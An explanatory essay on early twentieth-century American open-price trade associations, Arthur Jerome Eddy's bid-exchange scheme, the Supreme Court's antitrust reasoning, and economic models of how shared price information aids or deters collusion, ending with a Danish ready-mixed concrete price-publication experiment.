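# Open-price trade associations, the Supreme Court's information-exchange cases of 1921 to 1925, and safety sharing among rival AI developers

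## The law and the markets that produced open-price associations

An open-price association was a trade association whose members reported their prices, and often their sales, stocks and output, to one another without any stated agreement on what to charge. American manufacturers formed many of them between about 1911 and the early 1920s, in trades including hardwood lumber, maple flooring and linseed oil. Federal law forbade competitors to agree on prices, so the legality of these associations depended on whether sharing prices with a rival amounted to agreeing on them. The Supreme Court worked out its answer in a series of cases between 1921 and 1925. Those cases still matter to rivals who want to share information for other reasons, such as AI developers who might tell each other about accidents and test results.

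### Section 1 and the meaning of agreement

The relevant law was the Sherman Act, which passed the Senate by 51 votes to 1 and the House by 242 to 0, according to the National Archives' *Sherman Anti-Trust Act (1890)*. Its first target was the trust, an arrangement in which stockholders of several companies transferred their shares to a single board of trustees, who ran the companies as one. Section 1 went much further, outlawing any "restraint of trade" across state lines or with other countries through a "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy". Offenders risked a fine of up to $5,000 and a year in prison. The government could also ask a court to stop the conduct, and anyone whose business suffered could sue for three times the loss. Congress has since made the offense a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and prison terms of up to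 ten years, according to the current text on OpenJurist's *15 USC 1*.

A contract, combination or conspiracy needs at least two parties. A mill that raises its price on its own does not break Section 1, even if it expects its rivals to follow and they do. Section 2 covers the single firm that monopolizes. An agreement can break Section 1 without being signed or legally binding. A shared understanding reached over dinner is enough, and a court may infer it from what the diners do afterwards.

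Open-price associations fit awkwardly into this scheme because their members had plainly agreed to report. Prosecutors could attack that agreement as itself a restraint of trade because of its effect on prices, or they could treat the reports as evidence that the members had also secretly agreed on what to charge.

Ordinary price fixing raised no such puzzle. In December 1899 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Addyston Pipe and Steel Company v. United States*, a case about six makers of cast-iron pipe in Ohio, Kentucky, Alabama and Tennessee. The six had formed an association in December 1894 to end competition among themselves in some thirty-six states and territories. They reserved certain cities for particular members, such as Atlanta for one and St. Louis for another. In a long list of states, the seller paid a "bonus" of one to four dollars a ton into a common fund, which the members divided.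 The bonuses failed to raise prices outside the reserved cities, so from June 1895 a central board fixed the price of each job and auctioned the right to it among the members. The member that offered the largest bonus took the order, and the others submitted higher bids to make the sale look competitive.

In February 1896 the St. Louis water department asked for bids on 2,800 tons of pipe. The association had already set the price at $24 a ton and given the job to the Howard-Harrison Company of Bessemer, Alabama. That company's vice president had written to the other members that it would "be necessary to have two outside bidders". Two members bid $24.37 and $24.57, and Howard-Harrison won. The Chattanooga foundry, also a member, could have delivered the pipe for $17 to $18 a ton and still made a profit, so the city paid at least a third more than it had to.

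The pipe makers argued that they had combined only to escape ruinous competition. They also argued that choosing the bidder beforehand restrained nothing, since the city was always going to award one contract to one bidder. The Court rejected this because St. Louis paid more for its pipe than it would have under competition, and the higher price was itself the restraint. The Justices upheld the injunction against the association, narrowing it only to exclude trade within a single state.

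The association also had an auditor send every member a statement of all shipments twice a month, with a balance sheet of what each member owed or was due. The pipe makers used these reports to keep the accounts of a price-fixing ring. Fifteen years later, other industries tried to share similar reports without forming a ring.

### The rule of reason, and the per se rule that came later

Read literally, Section 1 outlaws a great deal of ordinary business, because almost any contract restrains someone. The Supreme Court nonetheless kept close to the literal reading in two railroad cases of 1897 and 1898, refusing to uphold the railroads' rate agreements even if the rates were reasonable. It changed course in *Standard Oil* on May 15, 1911. Chief Justice Edward White's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, read the Act as a ban on undue restraints only and told judges to identify them by "the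 rule of reason". Critics had reason to say that the Court had rewritten the statute. vLex's *Rule of Reason* recounts that the Senate had rejected a bill to the same effect in 1909, after a subcommittee warned that it would "entirely emasculate" the Act, and that White had dissented when the Court took the stricter view.

The opinion left open how a judge should tell a reasonable restraint from an unreasonable one. Justice Louis Brandeis gave a method in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago v. United States* (1918). Under a rule of the Chicago grain exchange, members bidding for grain not yet in the city between the close of the afternoon session (the "Call") and 9:30 the next morning had to bid the session's last price. Government lawyers offered no evidence that the rule had moved prices or hurt anyone. They argued that it was illegal simply because powerful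 traders had fixed a price. Brandeis replied that every agreement about trade restrains somebody, so the test is whether a restraint "merely regulates and perhaps thereby promotes competition" or suppresses it. A court must therefore study the business, its condition before and after the restraint, and the restraint's effects, history and purpose. Purpose matters because it helps a judge predict what a rule will do, though good motives do not save a harmful rule.

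On the facts, Brandeis thought the Call rule had done good, largely because it made a private trade public. Farmers and country dealers had previously sold "without adequate knowledge of actual market conditions". He later showed the same regard for market knowledge in the open-price cases.

Under the per se rule, by contrast, once the government proves an agreement of a condemned type, price fixing above all, the court hears no defense that the prices were fair or the trade in distress. This rule governs price-fixing rings today, but the Court stated it in full only in 1940, in a case about gasoline prices. The Court leaned toward it in *Addyston Pipe*, though even there it remarked that the pipe makers' prices were higher than was reasonable. Nineteen years later, the Chicago decision let a rule about prices stand. A lawyer advising a trade association in the 1910s could be sure that an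 outright price agreement like the pipe makers' was dangerous, but could only guess about anything milder.

### Trades with many sellers and no public price

Grain was traded on the Chicago exchange, where members made every bid and sale in public. Most manufactured goods had no such exchange. In a trade such as hardwood lumber, hundreds of mills, many small and far apart, sold much the same product through private bargaining, and no seller could look up what the others were charging.

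The fullest contemporary complaint about these markets came from Arthur Jerome Eddy (1859–1920), a Chicago lawyer who had already written a treatise on the law of business combinations. In *The New Competition*, Eddy (1912) argued that secrecy was the underlying problem and that rivals should disclose their prices and bids to one another. He was promoting his own plan and relied on anecdotes, though specific ones.

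Eddy questioned representatives of about twenty companies that bought steel from the rolling mills and competed sharply to sell what they made from it. Supposedly they all paid the same market price for steel, but they knew that firms with close ties to the mills got secret discounts of about 9 percent, and perhaps 18 percent. A company that estimated its costs at the official price would lose contract after contract to a favored rival without ever learning why. Asked to choose, these manufacturers said they would rather have the mills charge everyone the same price than have the power to fix the price of their own goods.

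Others concern buyers who invented offers. A farmer about to build a barn would take his list of materials from one lumber yard to the next and falsely claim at each that he had lower offers elsewhere. The yard could not check, so it risked losing the sale if it held its price and cutting the price needlessly if it didn't. Once it had cut, the farmer had a real low offer to take to the next yard. Coal dealers faced the same treatment, and by Eddy's account some made up the difference with short weight and inferior coal. In some towns the lumber yards had already dealt with false claims like the farmer's by secretly agreeing to tell each other what prices they had quoted to certain contractors.

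All this is the sellers' side. From the farmer's side, a yard that cuts its price for fear of losing an order is competing as it should, and a secret discount is often the first step in a general fall in prices. The pipe makers had also complained of ruinous competition, yet a member of their own ring could have supplied the St. Louis water department at a profit for six or seven dollars a ton less. In every later case, judges would have to face the question of whether a trade was in real distress or only disliked having rivals.

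### Fix prices, merge, or exchange information

A manufacturer in such a trade who wanted steadier prices had, around 1911, three courses open to him.

After *Addyston Pipe*, a manufacturer who fixed prices with his rivals was making the most legally dangerous choice open to him, risking prosecution, injunction and triple damages. Price fixing also tended to fail. Eddy quoted a group of competitors who said that as soon as they agreed on prices, there was "a race to the telephone" to book orders slightly below them. Members sometimes deposited large sums that they would forfeit if they cheated, and Eddy thought these penalties useless. He knew of exceptions, including one class of machinery whose makers had, with their customers' approval, jointly set prices at the start of each year for many years. But even the six pipe makers, who could at least watch one another, had to rebuild their scheme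 within months, so a ring of several hundred mills had little chance of success.

He could merge with his competitors, since companies that had become one could no longer conspire with each other. For a time the law seemed to leave such mergers alone. In 1895 the Supreme Court declined to act against a sugar company that controlled about 98 percent of the country's refining, reasoning that manufacturing was not commerce. Eddy believed that nearly every trust had grown out of price wars so severe that combination looked like the only escape, citing Standard Oil and U.S. Steel. By 1911 mergers had lost this protection. The Court had upheld the government's suit to dissolve the Northern Securities Company in 1904, and in *Standard Oil* it upheld the breakup of the oil combination. White reasoned that gathering so many companies' stock into one corporation raised a presumption of intent to dominate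 the industry, which the company's conduct then confirmed.

Even so, the rule of reason allowed many mergers that stopped well short of dominance. Mills that merged and charged a single price ran less legal risk than if they had stayed separate and agreed on that price. For most small owners, the obstacle to merging was practical, because someone had to raise the capital and hundreds of proprietors had to be willing to sell.

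The remaining course was to stay separate and exchange information. The law on this was unsettled, since the Supreme Court had not yet ruled on an association that shared prices without agreeing on them. Eddy wrote that the legality of such an association "could hardly be questioned" as long as its members made no agreement to fix prices or control competition. He also saw that members who met regularly to discuss their bids would be tempted to agree on them. His proposals for new legislation suggest that he wanted more legal certainty than existing law gave him. Near the end of *The New Competition*, he urged Congress to lift its restrictions on trade associations, on condition that each one file its articles with a federal department and open its meetings to government representatives.

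Eddy was part of a wider movement for a "new competition," which the historian Laura Phillips describes in *The Economics and Ideology of American Fair Trade*. She writes that the First World War and a new school of economists strengthened the movement. One of its most persistent backers, the American Fair Trade League, wanted looser antitrust laws so that firms could cooperate instead of consolidating.

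Brandeis shared that preference. He was a Boston lawyer known for attacking railroads and trusts, and he joined the Supreme Court in 1916. He distrusted large corporations more than agreements among small firms, and he did not think all price competition was healthy. In his essay *Competition That Kills* (available online from the University of Louisville), he objected to the Court's rule that a manufacturer could not bind retailers to a set price for its branded goods.

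### Chronology, 1911 to 1925

- **May 1911.** The Supreme Court adopts the rule of reason in *Standard Oil* and, two weeks later, applies it against the American Tobacco Company.
- **1912.** Eddy publishes *The New Competition*; a new edition of Eddy's book follows in 1913.
- **1913.** The federal government sues the Chicago Board of Trade over its Call rule, which dates from 1906.
- **1914.** Congress creates the Federal Trade Commission and passes the Clayton Act, which restricts some mergers.
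- **June 1916.** Brandeis takes his seat on the Supreme Court.
- **March 1918.** The Court upholds the Call rule, and Brandeis sets out the factors that a judge should weigh under the rule of reason.
- **March 1920.** The Court refuses to break up U.S. Steel and holds that size alone is no offense. Eddy dies the same year.
- **December 1921.** In *American Column and Lumber* the Court condemns the "Open Competition Plan" of the American Hardwood Manufacturers' Association. Brandeis dissents.
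- **June 1923.** In *American Linseed Oil* the Court condemns a second reporting scheme.
- **June 1925.** In *Maple Flooring* the Court approves a milder one, and on the same day it clears an association of cement makers.

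## Arthur Jerome Eddy's scheme for open prices

Exchanging information was the only course open to rival manufacturers around 1911 that had no established method, and Eddy set out to supply one. He wrote that years of close contact with groups of rivals had forced him to give up nearly all his early ideas about competition. *The New Competition* is partly a polemic, with "Competition is War" on its title page, and partly a manual so detailed that it specifies the color of the forms. The magazine *The World's Work* ran condensed versions of four chapters, so the plan reached general readers as well as the trades.

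### Secret, fixed and open prices

In Eddy's terms, a secret price is one that a seller gives to one customer and hides from everybody else, and a fixed price is one that rivals have agreed to charge. An open price is one that competitors and customers both know, and that the seller prints in his lists and marks on his goods wherever he can. In the chapter *The Open-Price Policy*, Eddy called competition under secret prices "false", under fixed prices "suppressed", and under open prices "true". For firms that had no price list because they bid separately for every job, an open price meant that every bidder for an order knew all the other bids and any changes to them.

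Eddy modeled his scheme on retail shops. Over about a century, American retailers had gone from bargaining with each customer to marking one price in plain figures, mainly because a merchant with many clerks could not let each of them haggle. Competitors could walk through a store and note its prices, and many stores advertised theirs every morning. Even so, expensive shops on Fifth Avenue kept their customers. Manufacturers still bargained. They published list prices that nobody expected to pay, gave discounts on top of discounts, and let every salesman lower the price a little to win an order.

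A manufacturer could change an open price whenever he liked and charge less for large orders, as long as he did so openly and treated all buyers alike.

Eddy admitted that an open price could look like a fixed one from outside. He believed that when a buyer used to varied, secret prices suddenly met the same price everywhere, a combination was behind it nine times out of ten. But prices could also converge gradually, without any agreement, as firms became more open. When every firm knew what the others asked, each held back from cutting "because he knows if one cuts all will". He counted this restraint as a benefit, though he thought stability that rested only on fear of a price war would give way in hard times.

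### Past sales and implied promises

Eddy sets out the scheme in the chapter *Open-Price Association*, which begins with two conversations of a kind he said was common. In one, the members of an association claim that they never talk about prices, and apparently travel a thousand miles once a month just to have lunch together. Eddy thought no self-respecting lawyer would let a client tell that to a court.

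In the other conversation, the members admit that each man stands up and announces his price, and that everybody's price turns out to be the same. They insist that they have agreed on nothing, and that they only exchange views and "let prices take care of themselves".

Eddy thought these franker men were probably within the law, and he had some official support. In 1911 the government had sued to dissolve a pool whose members met periodically to discuss prices, but it conceded in its complaint that meeting to exchange information and declare one's purposes was not by itself an illegal combination. Eddy still warned against the practice. A man who tells his rivals "My price is so and so" may be indirectly promising not to change it, and a court could infer that promise from what everyone charged afterwards. How far judges would go depended on how they applied the new rule of reason.

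Eddy's remedy was to have members report their past sales instead of their future plans. Each member would give the others the details of every sale he had made in the past month. An honest report of last month's prices contained no promise about next month's, and Eddy knew of no law against telling others what one had already done.

He then claimed that exchanging such reports would do more to steady prices than an agreement to maintain them. This was an excellent sales pitch to manufacturers, but it weakened his legal case. Under the rule of reason, a judge looks at a practice's purpose and effect, and one that steadies prices more effectively than price fixing is an obvious target.

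### One contract through the secretary's office

Eddy explained the scheme mainly through contract work, such as putting up a steel building. The association hires a secretary who has no connection with any member company, because he will hold information that he may pass on only in certain ways. Members send him the inquiries they receive from customers, the bids they make and the contracts they close. Eddy suggested white paper for inquiries, yellow for bids and blue for contracts. One association kept everything about a job in a single manila wrapper, so the job's whole history could be read in one place.

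Suppose an owner asks three members, Smith, Jones and Robinson, to bid on a building. Smith reports the inquiry. The secretary does not tell Jones or Robinson about it, and gives nobody a list of likely bidders. Eddy saw no legal objection to circulating such a list unless it led to collusion, but thought it safer not to. Instead, the secretary combines all the inquiries into a weekly bulletin on the amount and general character of prospective work. If the bulletin shows inquiries rising fast, members will be slower to fill their shops with low-priced jobs and prices will stiffen, as they do when the government reports a crop failure.

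Smith then makes his bid and files a copy, which the secretary holds until a second bid arrives. When Jones files his, the secretary sends each man a copy of the other's. When Robinson files, the secretary sends his bid to both of them and sends him theirs. A member therefore cannot see his rivals' bids until he has put in his own.

A cautious member may mark his bid "sealed". The secretary then shows it to no one until the owner has awarded the contract, and the member sees no one else's bid in the meantime. Eddy disliked this option as contrary to the spirit of the plan, but he sometimes found it was the only way to bring in skeptics. Members with a grievance occasionally threatened to seal their bids against one company but rarely did.

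When Smith learns that his bid is the highest, he may lower it at once, since the rules do not hold anyone to a bid "for the fraction of a second". But he must tell Jones and Robinson, and in fairness he must do so early enough for them to lower theirs. Eddy allowed bidders to cut their prices because men who needed work would do so anyway. In new associations, members who were used to price agreements bitterly reproached one another for cutting, so he wanted rules under which nobody could question the right to do it.

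The most common breach was the last-minute cut, in which a bidder lowered his price and signed the contract before notifying anyone. He would plead that the owner had given him no time. Eddy thought this was usually an excuse, and that the bidder had kept quiet because he feared the others would go lower still. An owner wants his bidders to feel that fear. If a bidder must announce a cut in time for his rivals to match it, the cut is much less likely to win him the job, so he has less reason to offer it.

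This part of the scheme also goes beyond what Eddy had argued was legally safe. His argument about past transactions covers only what happens after a contract is awarded. Before then, a bid is a live offer, and the secretary sends copies of it to rivals who are still deciding what to charge.

When the owner chooses a bidder, the winner files the contract and the secretary reports it to the other bidders. They compare it with the winning bid to see whether the owner let the job on easier conditions than he had asked them to bid on. The secretary also opens any sealed bids.

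Finally, the members must meet in person at least once a month to discuss that month's work, and each company must send someone who knows the business and can speak for it. Routine business comes first, and Eddy wanted plenty of it because it softened the complaints. Then each member reports on his trade. In one association the members even told each other what they had paid for raw materials. After that the presiding officer calls each member's name and asks whether anyone has a complaint or a question about the work he took that month, while the secretary has the files at hand.

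According to Eddy, members typically asked one another why a bid had come in late, whether a man had changed the specifications without noting it, whether he had a private understanding with the owner, and why he had put in a lower bid after receiving a copy of the questioner's. The rules let members complain about the circumstances of a price cut but not about the cut itself. A man asked the last question in front of competitors he would face again the next month would hardly notice the difference. Most discussions of a broken rule ended with a promise to do better. Eddy meant better reporting, but a member might easily have taken it to mean fewer cuts.

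### Getting rivals to tell the truth

Eddy had to explain why men who cheated on price agreements would keep an agreement to report. He argued that a price agreement depends on its members trusting one another, and that each member cheats first because he expects somebody else to cheat. Reports, however, cover facts that will come out anyway. Buyers boast of secret discounts, and purchasing agents tell their employers about them to get credit, usually with some exaggeration. A member who lied to the secretary could therefore expect his rivals to learn the truth from a customer.

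Eddy advised organizers to start by assuming that nobody could be trusted, and to go no faster than the most skeptical member. One group had been in a price-fixing ring that broke up bitterly, and most of its members refused to exchange bids. But they were willing to file sealed bids and open them once the owner had awarded the contract, if only to learn whether purchasers had been lying to them. The next day four or five told the secretary to exchange their bids at once. Within two months all the members were doing the same.

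Members had to commit for at least a year, because men who joined hoping for higher prices dropped out when prices did not rise. Eddy warned that competition might even grow fiercer at first. His warning supports his claim that the plan was not price-fixing in disguise, but the dropouts show that many members expected it to raise prices.

Eddy wanted the associations to do more than circulate bids. When representatives of twelve large manufacturers compared their methods of estimating costs, no two agreed on all the items to charge against a job. A committee worked for about four months on a schedule that listed every item and left the amounts blank. This is the most defensible part of the program, because a firm that forgets some of its expenses can bid below cost without knowing it, and the blank schedule corrects that mistake without revealing any firm's figures to its rivals.

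In another, more dangerous proposal, Eddy wanted a committee to study the position of every plant so that the association could help each member, as far as the law allowed, to hold the trade "legitimately belonging to it". His example was a plant in Minneapolis that bought its material in Pennsylvania and competed with Pennsylvania firms for customers in the Northwest. He denied that this had anything to do with dividing up business, and he thought that publishing the facts would usually be enough. But a member who accepted the committee's finding would stay out of another's territory, much as the cast-iron pipe makers had stayed out of one another's reserved cities.

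Eddy reported that under his scheme firms stopped making spiteful bids, which they had submitted with no chance of getting the work, only to make the winner do it for nothing. He also reported fewer bids below cost and fewer very high ones. He had experience of several associations, but he published no prices from before and after the scheme, so readers have only his word for these results.

### Why buyers had to approve

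One of Eddy's stories shows what a buyer stood to lose. A member of an open-price association called on the purchasing agent of a large railroad about an order. The agent pretended to look through his papers and said that two or three bids were lower. The bidder took from his pocket the secretary's abstract of the bids, which showed his own as the lowest, and offered to telephone the secretary to check. The agent smiled and gave him the order. (The trick works only if every bidder belongs to the association, since the abstract would not include an outsider's bid.)

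Eddy nonetheless held that buyers needed to understand and approve the movement as much as sellers did, and he thought this set it apart from every older kind of association. One reason was that most buyers also compete. A merchant needs to know whether the shop next door pays less for the same goods, and a farmer buying a reaper would like to know what his neighbor paid. Only a buyer who believes he is getting a better deal than the rest gains from secrecy, and he may well be wrong.

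Customers' approval would also protect the association. Eddy wanted it to hold its meetings with the doors open, invite doubting customers to watch, and keep records that any public official could inspect. If customers had seen everything and not objected, a prosecutor would find it harder to argue that the members had a hidden purpose.

Eddy also needed buyers to help standardize contracts, because a fair form required both sides to agree. The existing forms favored buyers. One railroad's clause made the contractor pay for injuries caused by the railroad's own negligence. Another railroad asked for bids on about 3,000 tons of steel, promised to take at least 2,500, and reserved the right to demand 6,000. General contractors would use a steel firm's low bid to win a job and then shop that bid around for a lower one. Eddy wanted steel firms to refuse to bid for any contractor who would not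 promise the work to the firm whose bid the contractor used.

Eddy argued that sellers who agreed on the time and manner of performance could still compete as keenly as before, so long as each set his own price. He reported that many good lawyers doubted this. His argument goes well beyond sharing information, because sellers who jointly refuse certain terms have agreed on how to trade.

Eddy went further and asked why members should not resolve in advance never to revise a bid, as the government required of firms bidding for public work. But the government made that rule as the buyer, to protect itself. Under Eddy's proposal, the sellers would make the rule, and they could see one another's bids. The resolution would also take away members' freedom to cut their bids, which was his basis for claiming that exchanging bids preserved competition.

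Eddy's working scheme did not routinely give buyers the reports. The secretary sent copies of bids to the other bidders. A customer could attend the meeting, but it was held after the owner had let the contract. Eddy's ideal was an exchange where every bid went up on a blackboard for all to see, but he conceded that for the present it was hard enough to get men to exchange bids "more or less furtively".

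Eddy proposed a federal law to close part of the gap. The law would have made it an offense to refuse to tell a buyer when others had paid less for similar goods. A federal commission would have had the power to let customers, suppliers and employees into an association's meetings and, if someone complained, to revise the association's prices or dissolve it. These considerable powers suggest that Eddy did not expect publicity among sellers to protect buyers by itself.

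### Objections and spread

The manufacturers Eddy was trying to recruit were the first to object. Some refused to show rivals their bids or their customers' contracts. Others had come to raise prices and complained that freedom to cut prices would leave them wide open to competition. Large companies asked what they would gain from teaching a small competitor how to run his business. Eddy told them that they would gain the competitor's friendship and that he would bid more intelligently, which would make them money.

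In the March 1913 *Political Science Quarterly*, the review *The New Competition, by Arthur J. Eddy* (1913) opened by distinguishing the competition on which economists base their theories and jurists their rules from the kind that "destroys the peace of mind of the business man". Eddy wrote mostly about the second kind. He seldom offered any measure of whether customers were paying too much other than the manufacturer's peace of mind, which is a poor one.

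Eddy complained that economists treated people's natural tendency to buy where goods are cheapest and sell where prices are highest as a law that nobody might interfere with. His counterexample was tin plate. Americans had bought it cheaply from Britain until the tariff of 1890 raised its price. By 1898 the United States had 41 plants of its own, and they had competed so hard that their owners soon combined and closed several of them. U.S. Steel took over the combination in 1901, and by the time Eddy wrote, the government was suing to break up U.S. Steel. He was right that Congress had restrained trade to give the makers a profit and that the government had then prosecuted them for restraining trade for the same purpose. But his example doesn't show that either the tariff or the combination made buyers of tin plate better off.

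In *Communities of Competitors* (2016), Gerald Berk asks whether business cooperation can survive a single member who hopes to gain by cheating, and whether it can improve products and production or merely moves wealth from consumers to business. Eddy had a serious answer to the first question, because his scheme replaced a promise that members had good reason to break with reports that rivals could check. He offered little on the second beyond the cost schedule. Phillips describes the wider movement as an experiment that let associations "determine prices, allocate markets" and consult continuously, a description Eddy would have rejected.

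In 1912 the scheme was still new. Eddy wrote in one place that no association of contractors or manufacturers had ever collected its members' inquiries, bids and contracts, and in another that the plan had done some good wherever anyone had tried it. The first claim presumably excepted the groups he had advised himself. He named none of them, though many of his examples come from firms that fabricated steel for buildings and railroads.

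Within about a decade, reporting schemes had spread to trades that worked quite differently. The hardwood mills' Open Competition Plan covered lumber that members sold from stock, and makers of linseed oil and maple flooring also reported to one another. Some defenders of these associations thought Eddy's name for them fanciful and preferred to speak of collecting and distributing statistics. The Senate asked for an investigation, and the Federal Trade Commission responded with *Open-price trade associations* (1929), a report of more than 500 pages.

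### Brandeis before he joined the Court

Brandeis's best-known work on cooperation among businesses in these years was his campaign against the Court's 1911 ruling on retail prices for branded goods. He helped to popularize the name "fair trade" for the practice the Court had forbidden, and he testified before a House committee during the Congress of 1913 to 1915. Eddy disliked the ruling too. In his first chapter he quoted Justice Holmes's remark, in dissent, that people greatly exaggerate the value of competition in fixing a fair price.

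Phillips Sawyer (the same historian as Phillips, under a later name) writes in *California Fair Trade* that for Brandeis, fair trade meant protecting associations of independent firms, which he saw as little different from labor unions or farmers' cooperatives. Eddy had made a similar comparison, arguing that if workers could lawfully combine to fix wages, employers could lawfully combine to fix prices. Brandeis's comparison rested on his distrust of large corporations.

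Brandeis's campaign over retail prices does not settle what he thought about rivals sharing information. A manufacturer who sets the shop price of his own brand controls his distributors but still competes with other brands. The members of an open-price association compete with each other, so the danger to buyers is more direct. His sympathy for small firms that cooperated applied to both practices, but a judge could not use it to decide which reports were harmless.

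Brandeis's opinion in the Chicago Board of Trade case of 1918, two years after he joined the Court, is a better guide. The market knowledge he valued there went to farmers and country dealers, who were on the other side of the bargain from the Board's members. In Eddy's working scheme, the secretary sent the bids only to the sellers.

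## How exchanged information changes prices

Economists since Eddy's time have described two opposite effects of exchanging information. It can help sellers match output to demand, which reduces waste and may lower prices. It can also help them catch a member who has secretly cut his price, and a seller who expects to be caught has little reason to cut.

### What a seller learns from the trade's figures

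A mill owner whose orders fall has to guess whether builders everywhere have stopped buying or a rival has taken his customers with a lower price. If every mill reports its orders and a secretary circulates the total, chance changes in individual mills' orders largely cancel out, and each owner gets a better estimate of demand. *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* (Genesove and Mullin, 1999) cites theoretical work in which this kind of pooling lowers firms' costs by helping them plan production and stocks. The Sugar Institute was the trade association of American cane sugar refiners from 1928 to 1936. A vice president of one refiner used its industry figures to judge how well his own company was doing.

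Firms can plan and compare themselves with others using only a total or an average, without seeing another firm's figures. But a refiner who knows the industry's total sales can calculate his own share. If his share drops while the total holds steady, he may suspect that a rival is giving secret discounts.

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) assumed that sellers in a concentrated trade would like to collude to charge the monopoly price, and asked why they so often fail. He argued that a member who can secretly undercut the agreed price earns more than one who keeps to it, so the members have to police each other. Policing mostly means detecting cuts, because rivals who learn of a cut will match it and make it unprofitable. A group that detects cuts slowly has to settle for a price not far above the competitive level.

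Stigler calculated how much business a seller could win by secretly cutting prices before his rivals became suspicious, if they could observe only the movement of customers. Suppose ten sellers serve a hundred buyers, and each buyer has a 90 percent chance of returning to his usual seller. The price cutter could take customers worth about 5 percent of his normal sales from each rival, or about 50 percent from all nine, before any rival's losses looked like more than chance. If the nine rivals pooled their records, he could gain only about 29 percent. These figures depend on the threshold Stigler chose for suspicion, and he warned that one of the firms pooling its records might itself be secretly cutting prices.

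Rivals who can see each other's prices do not need to make such inferences. Stigler considered the government's practice of opening sealed bids in public, with each bidder's price and specifications, "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". He expected collusion to work best against buyers who report correctly what sellers have offered them, and to work badly in construction, where the large buyers change constantly and nobody can tell whether the winning firm cut its price. Eddy's secretary gave steel contractors much the same information that public bid openings gave firms bidding for government work.

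### How quickly rivals must find out

*Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly* (Overgaard and Møllgaard, 2005) derives a general formula for how fast detection has to be, which Stigler did not give. The formula becomes simple when the sellers are all alike.

Suppose n sellers of an identical product charge the same high price and divide a monthly profit of M equally. Let d be the value today of a dollar that arrives next month, which makes d a little less than 1. A seller who keeps to the high price forever earns M/n a month, and those earnings are worth (M/n)/(1 − d) today.

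Suppose he secretly charges slightly less. All the buyers come to him, and he collects almost all of M every month until his rivals find out, after a detection lag of T months. They then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. The cheat's profits are worth M(1 − d^T)/(1 − d) today.

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if M/n is at least M(1 − d^T), which simplifies to

d^T ≥ 1 − 1/n.

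M drops out, so in this model the condition is the same for small and large overcharges. Adding sellers makes the condition harder to meet, because each honest member's share shrinks while the cheat still takes everything. A longer lag also makes it harder.

If d is 0.99, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 13 percent a year, the longest lag at which a high price can hold is as follows.

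| Number of sellers | Longest detection lag |
|---|---|
| 2 | 69 months |
| 3 | 40 months |
| 10 | 10.5 months |
| 22 | 4.6 months |
| 100 | 1 month |
| 365 | about 8 days |

The maple flooring case involved 22 firms, and the hardwood mills' Plan had 365 members. By this calculation, the flooring makers could have policed a high price with quarterly reports, while the hardwood mills would have needed weekly reports, which they had. Eddy's monthly meetings would have been frequent enough for a group of up to a hundred firms.

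Overgaard and Møllgaard also consider the case in which rivals have only some chance of discovering each month's cheating, but discover it promptly when they do. With d at 0.99, a group of 22 can still hold a high price if that chance is at least about 21 percent a month.

These numbers depend on several assumptions, and the least plausible is that every seller belongs to the group. An outsider can undercut the members however closely they watch each other. Many hardwood mills never joined the Plan, so the eight-day figure does not show that its members could have kept prices up.

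The formula also assumes that any one seller could supply the whole market. A small sawmill could not, so it would gain much less from cheating than the formula implies, and a group of such mills could tolerate a longer lag. A real cheat would also offer his discount only to a few large buyers, gaining less but keeping the secret longer, because his rivals would notice if they lost all their customers. By contrast, if punishment is shorter than the formula assumes and rivals return to the high price after a few months, a cheat loses less, and they have to detect cheating sooner to deter it. The model also assumes equal costs, steady demand and sellers who expect to stay in the trade indefinitely.

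When the condition is met, a high price can last, but so can a competitive price and many prices in between. The sellers still need some way to settle on one. Overgaard and Møllgaard therefore distinguish between reports of past sales, which help a group enforce a price, and talk about future plans, which helps it choose one. Eddy preferred reports of past sales, which made an agreement harder to infer but gave members the information they would need to enforce one.

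### Sharing by firms that do not collude

The detection model applies to sellers who are trying to maintain a common price. In several papers between 1984 and 1986, the economists Xavier Vives, Esther Gal-Or and Carl Shapiro studied firms that each pursue their own profit and compete only once, so none can punish another later. Before learning its private information, each firm commits either to share it truthfully or to keep it private. The results depend on what the firms share and on whether they compete by setting prices or output.

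Shapiro examined firms that choose how much to produce and know only their own costs. In an example with two such firms, each extra ton sold lowers the price by a dollar. If they keep their costs secret, a firm whose cost rises by a dollar a ton cuts its output by half a ton. If they share their costs, it cuts output by two-thirds of a ton because it expects its rival to expand, and the rival adds a third of a ton. Total output therefore falls by a third of a ton instead of a half. Sharing shifts production to the lower-cost firm and raises profits. The average price stays the same but varies less from month to month, which makes buyers slightly worse off. Because they buy more when the price is low, they gain more from a price drop than they lose from an equal rise.

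Gal-Or and Vives studied information about demand. A firm that chooses its output would rather keep good news to itself, because a rival who heard it would produce more and push the price down. Buyers would prefer that firms share the news, because they would then get more of the product when they most wanted it. Vives found the opposite for firms that set prices for competing products. These firms want to share, because both can charge more when both know that demand is strong. Buyers lose, since prices rise just when they want the product most.

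So consumers gain in only one of these cases, and in that case the firms would choose not to share. But Overgaard and Møllgaard report that Vives, in later work with Kai-Uwe Kühn, is skeptical about using such models in antitrust. An agency seldom knows the details that determine the answer, such as whether changes in cost or demand affect the whole trade or only particular firms.

In another model by Vives, which Genesove and Mullin discuss, associations may have an innocent reason to share their reports only with members. If outsiders can read the reports for free, firms have no reason to pay to join, and the exchange collapses. Vives assumed that no firm was large enough to affect the market, which was not true of sugar refining.

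### When rivals could see each other's discounts

The best-known natural experiment took place in Denmark, where makers of ready-mixed concrete published list prices but gave confidential discounts, typically of a quarter or more. In October 1993 the country's antitrust authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged, hoping that builders would use them to bargain. It collected invoice prices for two standard grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions. For each plant it published the list price, the average price and the average of the five lowest prices, usually about three months after the sales.

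*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices for the two grades then rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was only 1 to 2 percent. The sharpest change came around Aarhus, the second-largest city, where three companies owned the four plants that had nearly all the local business. The authority released its first figures in April 1994, and prices at these plants jumped by 20 to 25 percent between April and July. Individual prices had differed from the average by up to 30 percent at the start, but by only 2 to 4 percent at the end, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

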